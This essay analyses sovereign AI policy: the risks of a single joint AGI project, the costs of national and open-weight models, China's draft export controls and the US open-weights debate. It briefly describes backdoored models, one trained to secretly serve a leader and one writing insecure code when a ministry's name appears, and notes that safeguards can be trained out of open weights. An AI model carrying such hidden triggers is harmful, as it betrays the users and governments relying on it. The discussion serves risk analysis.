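Forethought worries most that a single public-private project would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had trained a model to secretly serve one leader's interests. The project would also be closer to the US president than several competing companies are. Anthropic and the Pentagon could part ways in February because each had alternatives, which neither would have under a single project.

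The 2024 note concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, but calls the question "very unclear". The 2026 Intelsat plan from the same organization tentatively favors an international project. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the case for a joint project depends on the alternative. If Washington is going to build AGI in a single government project anyway, adding allies limits its power, but merging several well-regulated companies into one project would remove existing limits.

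Belfield argues that rising costs are shrinking the number of frontier developers even without a merger. Forethought replies that high costs reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one, and this year's revenue growth supports that reply.

A joint project could also do only the most expensive part. Forethought suggests a central body that trains and safety-tests a base model, then shares a version nearly as good as its best with several companies, which adapt it and compete for customers. A hospital could then change suppliers after a price rise or a service failure, though a flaw in the base model would still affect every supplier. Alternatively, rules could require the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, rivals would be at most about 17 months behind,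 a much larger gap than that of the best free models today.

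## National models and open weights as a fallback

A country can prepare for losing access to American models without waiting for a treaty or a joint laboratory. It can download an open-weight model, adapt it to its own language and buy chips to run it, or it can try to train its own model. Governments call both approaches "sovereign AI", and the cost ranges from a few million dollars to tens of billions.

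### What each part costs

Woodward and Rogoyski give a rough cost for each part of sovereign AI. These are estimates of the order of magnitude, not budgets.

| Part | Rough cost | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Running models at home for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier or government cuts off a model |
| Controlling data, with the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work | Foreigners can see sensitive data |
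| Adapting existing models to local languages and fields | Less than $10 million per model | The market neglects local needs |
| Testing models and training people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Nobody can judge or use the available models |
| Training a frontier model | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, plus $3–5 billion for 100,000 chips | Foreign developers withhold their next model |

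The figure in the last row is probably too low, because a developer also pays for experiments and failed runs. Anthropic's research computing alone costs around $20 billion a year, by the rough estimate used earlier.

A smaller model is far cheaper to train from scratch. A South Korean group led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights, in about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips, according to CNAS. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the run cost between $5 million and $8 million. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation from the number of weights active at once (33 billion) and the tokens of training text (10 trillion):

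6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the withdrawn Diffusion Framework would have controlled a model's weights.

### What governments are buying

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), first published in April, tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. To count, a project needs substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data, and an explicit link to national strategic interests. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), there were 184 projects in 67 countries by the end of June, and 40 percent of those countries had only one.

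Spending is much more concentrated than the number of projects suggests. The ten largest spenders account for about 90 percent of disclosed investment, and two of them, the United Arab Emirates and Japan, account for nearly two-thirds. But these totals mix money already spent with plans governments have only announced, so they are a poor guide to how many chips each country has.

More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent after April, but these figures overstate how independent the projects are. The index lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, for example, even though its developers trained it on Nvidia chips.

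| Program | What it controls | What it still imports |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Capital, sites and its own Falcon models | Chips, cloud operators and US export permission |
| EU | Sites, data rules and access to public computers | Nearly all its AI chips |
| India | Indian-language models and their use in public services | Chips and some of the capital |
| Japan | Some models and computing of its own | Most AI chips, and manufacturing for others |

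The UAE has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus. Its government owns the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, but the American company Oracle operates it using Nvidia chips, so an order from Washington to Oracle could disrupt the cloud. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* finds that American partnerships in the Gulf vary widely in how much operational control the United States keeps.

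The EU wants to mobilize €200 billion, partly for its AI gigafactories. If each of the seven now out for bidding gets about 100,000 chips, they will have about 700,000 in total. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000, with a stated plan to reach a million. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry, but power is a small part of a data center's cost, so Europe's dependence on chips is the more serious problem.

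India has 11 projects, more than any other country in the index, and is one of the few with working programs in computing, models and data. Its government supports Sarvam, whose models handle Indian languages in health care and education. India will still depend on others for hardware, including a supercomputer with American chips and Emirati financing.

Japan is building a limited fallback while staying closely tied to foreign suppliers. A table in Lawfare lists Fugaku-LLM, an open model that Japanese researchers trained from scratch. They used a supercomputer with Japanese-designed processors, but TSMC made them in Taiwan. Chatham House notes that Japan has also signed partnership deals with Nvidia.

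### What a downloaded copy protects

*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan's 2026 preprint, makes the strongest case for open weights: "a government that holds the weights commands the capability on its own terms." This is true of the copy the government holds, because no supplier or other government can recall it.

The US government wants similar protection for itself. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a June 2026 memorandum telling national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

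The chips needed to run one copy of a model are fairly cheap. Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3, and K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of about the same size (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 64 chips cost about $2–3 million. A $100 million budget would buy enough chips for 30 to 50 copies, before paying for staff and power. That could support essential government services, but probably not a large country's whole economy.

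### How far behind the open models are

On the index that Raschka uses, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro (93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3) scored 337 and Amazon's Ergo (177 days behind) scored 323, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Ergo matches the score of Claude Fable 5, which went offline in June, so an ally can now keep a permanent copy of an American model that is about as capable overall as Fable 5.

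The lag grows every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July, and about 195 days behind when K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4. A country that used only Kimi models and updated immediately would have been nearly five months behind on average over that period.

Other measures give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, sometimes without meaning to, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model would perform on an unfamiliar job in a hospital.

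Mozilla estimates the lag at about 4.4 months on the length of software tasks that models can finish half the time. If that length doubles every D months, an open model that is L months behind manages tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Mozilla uses a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which implies that they can manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. When a closed model can manage a 12-hour task, an open one can manage a task of about seven hours. With METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio is 2.3 and the open model can manage a task of about five hours. The same lag in months therefore produces a larger gap in task length when progress is faster.

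### Weaknesses of the fallback

A country with a downloaded model will probably need someone else's next release to keep up with the frontier. Most national projects already depend on foreign models. Of the 25 model projects in the CNAS index that disclose their starting point, 14 use Meta's Llama. Alibaba's Qwen appears in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE.

Users can also train the safeguards out of an open-weight model. A hospital can add its own filters and restrict who logs in, but it can't stop a criminal elsewhere from running an unprotected copy.

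It is also hard to know what a model learned in training. A developer could in principle train a model to write insecure code whenever a particular ministry's name appears, and testers who never tried that name would miss the behavior. Running the model on an isolated network stops it from sending data abroad but doesn't remove hidden behavior. American models could have the same problem, although an ally may trust their developers more.

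Switzerland chose the opposite trade-off with Apertus. A public consortium released the weights, data and training code, so outsiders can check far more than they can with Kimi. Apertus is well below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with Meta's Llama Scout. Llama Scout is itself far from the best model available, so this is evidence only that a weaker model can be good enough for one job.

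Open weights don't remove the dependence on chips. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the index, and the US government continues to add restrictions on chip sales abroad. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that a November rule requires licenses for five more countries.

### China's draft export rules

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) lists three alternative criteria for restricting a large model: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least two trillion weights, or a place in the global top ten on major public tests. Exporters of a restricted technology would need a license. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with three trillion weights, appears to qualify on size alone.

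MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases would need a license, which the ministry says it would grant automatically. Foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps would not count as a technology export.

The proposal is almost the reverse of Washington's June order, which shut off hosted access. China would leave hosted access open and oversee transfers of the underlying technology. This protects the kind of access that is less secure for a dependent country. The draft is fairly mild for now because licensing is automatic, but once every release needs a license, officials can block a release by changing how they grant licenses.

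The draft is also milder than the measures discussed in July. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The ministry's stated reasons in October included preventing misuse of systems that write malicious software. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts told Global Times that updating the list was routine and would not impede international exchange.

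Public comments closed on November 15, and no final list appears to have followed by early December. Companies have nonetheless had to register exports of the listed technologies since October 16. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing within a week. The new system also did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro, China's best open model, less than three weeks after the draft.

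### American limits on Chinese models

Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a US interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and the other firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The list limits what American companies may export to a listed firm. Being listed would hinder DeepSeek but would not by itself forbid a French hospital from running a DeepSeek model.

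Mozilla reported that by September Washington had debated a ban on open models and decided against it. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that no Chinese open-weight developer had been added to the Entity List over copying American models. The American response instead consisted of technical defenses against copying, limits on government purchases and support for American open models.

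A future ban could still affect allies, depending on where they run the model. If the US government forbade American companies to host Kimi, a hospital that rents it from Amazon's cloud would lose access, but a hospital running its own copy on its own chips would not. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, of which chips are the most obvious.

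*Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) argues that the United States should spread its own models abroad while China restricts access. The October draft weakens that contrast because it leaves hosted Chinese models available and makes open releases fairly easy. An American competitor to Kimi would have to be good enough and cheap enough to win users who still have a choice. Ergo is a start but is about three months behind Kimi.

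### The July dispute over open weights

The argument became public after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and reports emerged that Washington might restrict Chinese open models. On July 22, the Little Tech Association wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, including Y Combinator and Proton. It asked for safeguards based on what a model can do, who uses it and how they deploy it, rather than limits on publishing weights.

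Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla and others issued a joint statement. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. The leading closed-model developers did not sign the first version. That same week, OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case to officials about Chinese open models.

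The best argument for restricting open weights is that a release cannot be undone. If a closed model turns out to help attackers, its developer can add a filter or shut it down, as happened with Fable. Nobody can do this for every copy of Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in tests.

But an American ban would not take K3 away from attackers who already have it. It would mainly restrict companies that obey American law, including the defenders the joint statement describes. A ban could slow attackers only by discouraging the next release, perhaps because Chinese developers would lose customers. Moonshot already gives its weights away, so the lost business might not change its plans.

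As a compromise, the startups' letter accepts stricter rules for government systems that use models developed, controlled or remotely operated by a company in a rival country. An American company running a downloaded copy would not face those rules unless the foreign developer kept some control or access to data. The letter adds that most people will use such large models through cloud companies, which can check customers and log their activity. These checks would catch careless criminals, but a hostile government or a rich criminal group could buy the 64 chips itself.

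Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia and Microsoft can sell chips and cloud services to people who run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose sales to those models. A survey cited in the letter found that nearly half of the Y Combinator companies that responded used open-weight models for most of the AI work in their finished products. The association represents these startups, so the survey probably overstates how common this is, but their reliance on open models explains why they cared.

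### Which jobs a fallback can do

A model some months behind the frontier is good enough for work whose standard stays fairly constant. If a model could write accurate discharge letters in September, it can still do so in December, even if a newer model could write them with less supervision. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive automation.

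| Job | Is a fallback three to six months behind enough? |
|---|---|
| Discharge letters, translation and routine forms | Yes, after local testing |
| Sorting security alerts and deciding which updates to install first | Mostly |
| Software tasks that take a skilled person a few hours | Mostly, with more supervision |
| Searching national software for new security flaws | Partly |
| Competing with the leaders in AI research | No |

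Woodward and Rogoyski think much cyber defense doesn't need the newest model. Using an older model to sort alerts and review code is useful even when the attacker has a better one. When searching for unknown flaws, it matters more whether the defender finds them before the attacker does. A defender who downloads Kimi has the same tool as an attacker who downloads it, but an attacker with illegal access to a newer closed model may find flaws that Kimi misses. An ally therefore still has good reason to want a restricted American model for this work.

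Competing with the leaders depends even more on having the newest model. If a drug company's AI can complete research tasks of five to seven hours while a rival's can complete 12-hour tasks, the company needs more staff time for the same work. A few weeks of this might not matter much, but after a year the rival could have a better drug.

Even for routine work, the fallback needs enough computing capacity to serve everyone who would switch to it at once. If Washington cut off all American models, hospitals, tax offices and banks would turn to the national system on the same day, and a ministry that had bought chips only for its own staff would be unable to serve most of them.
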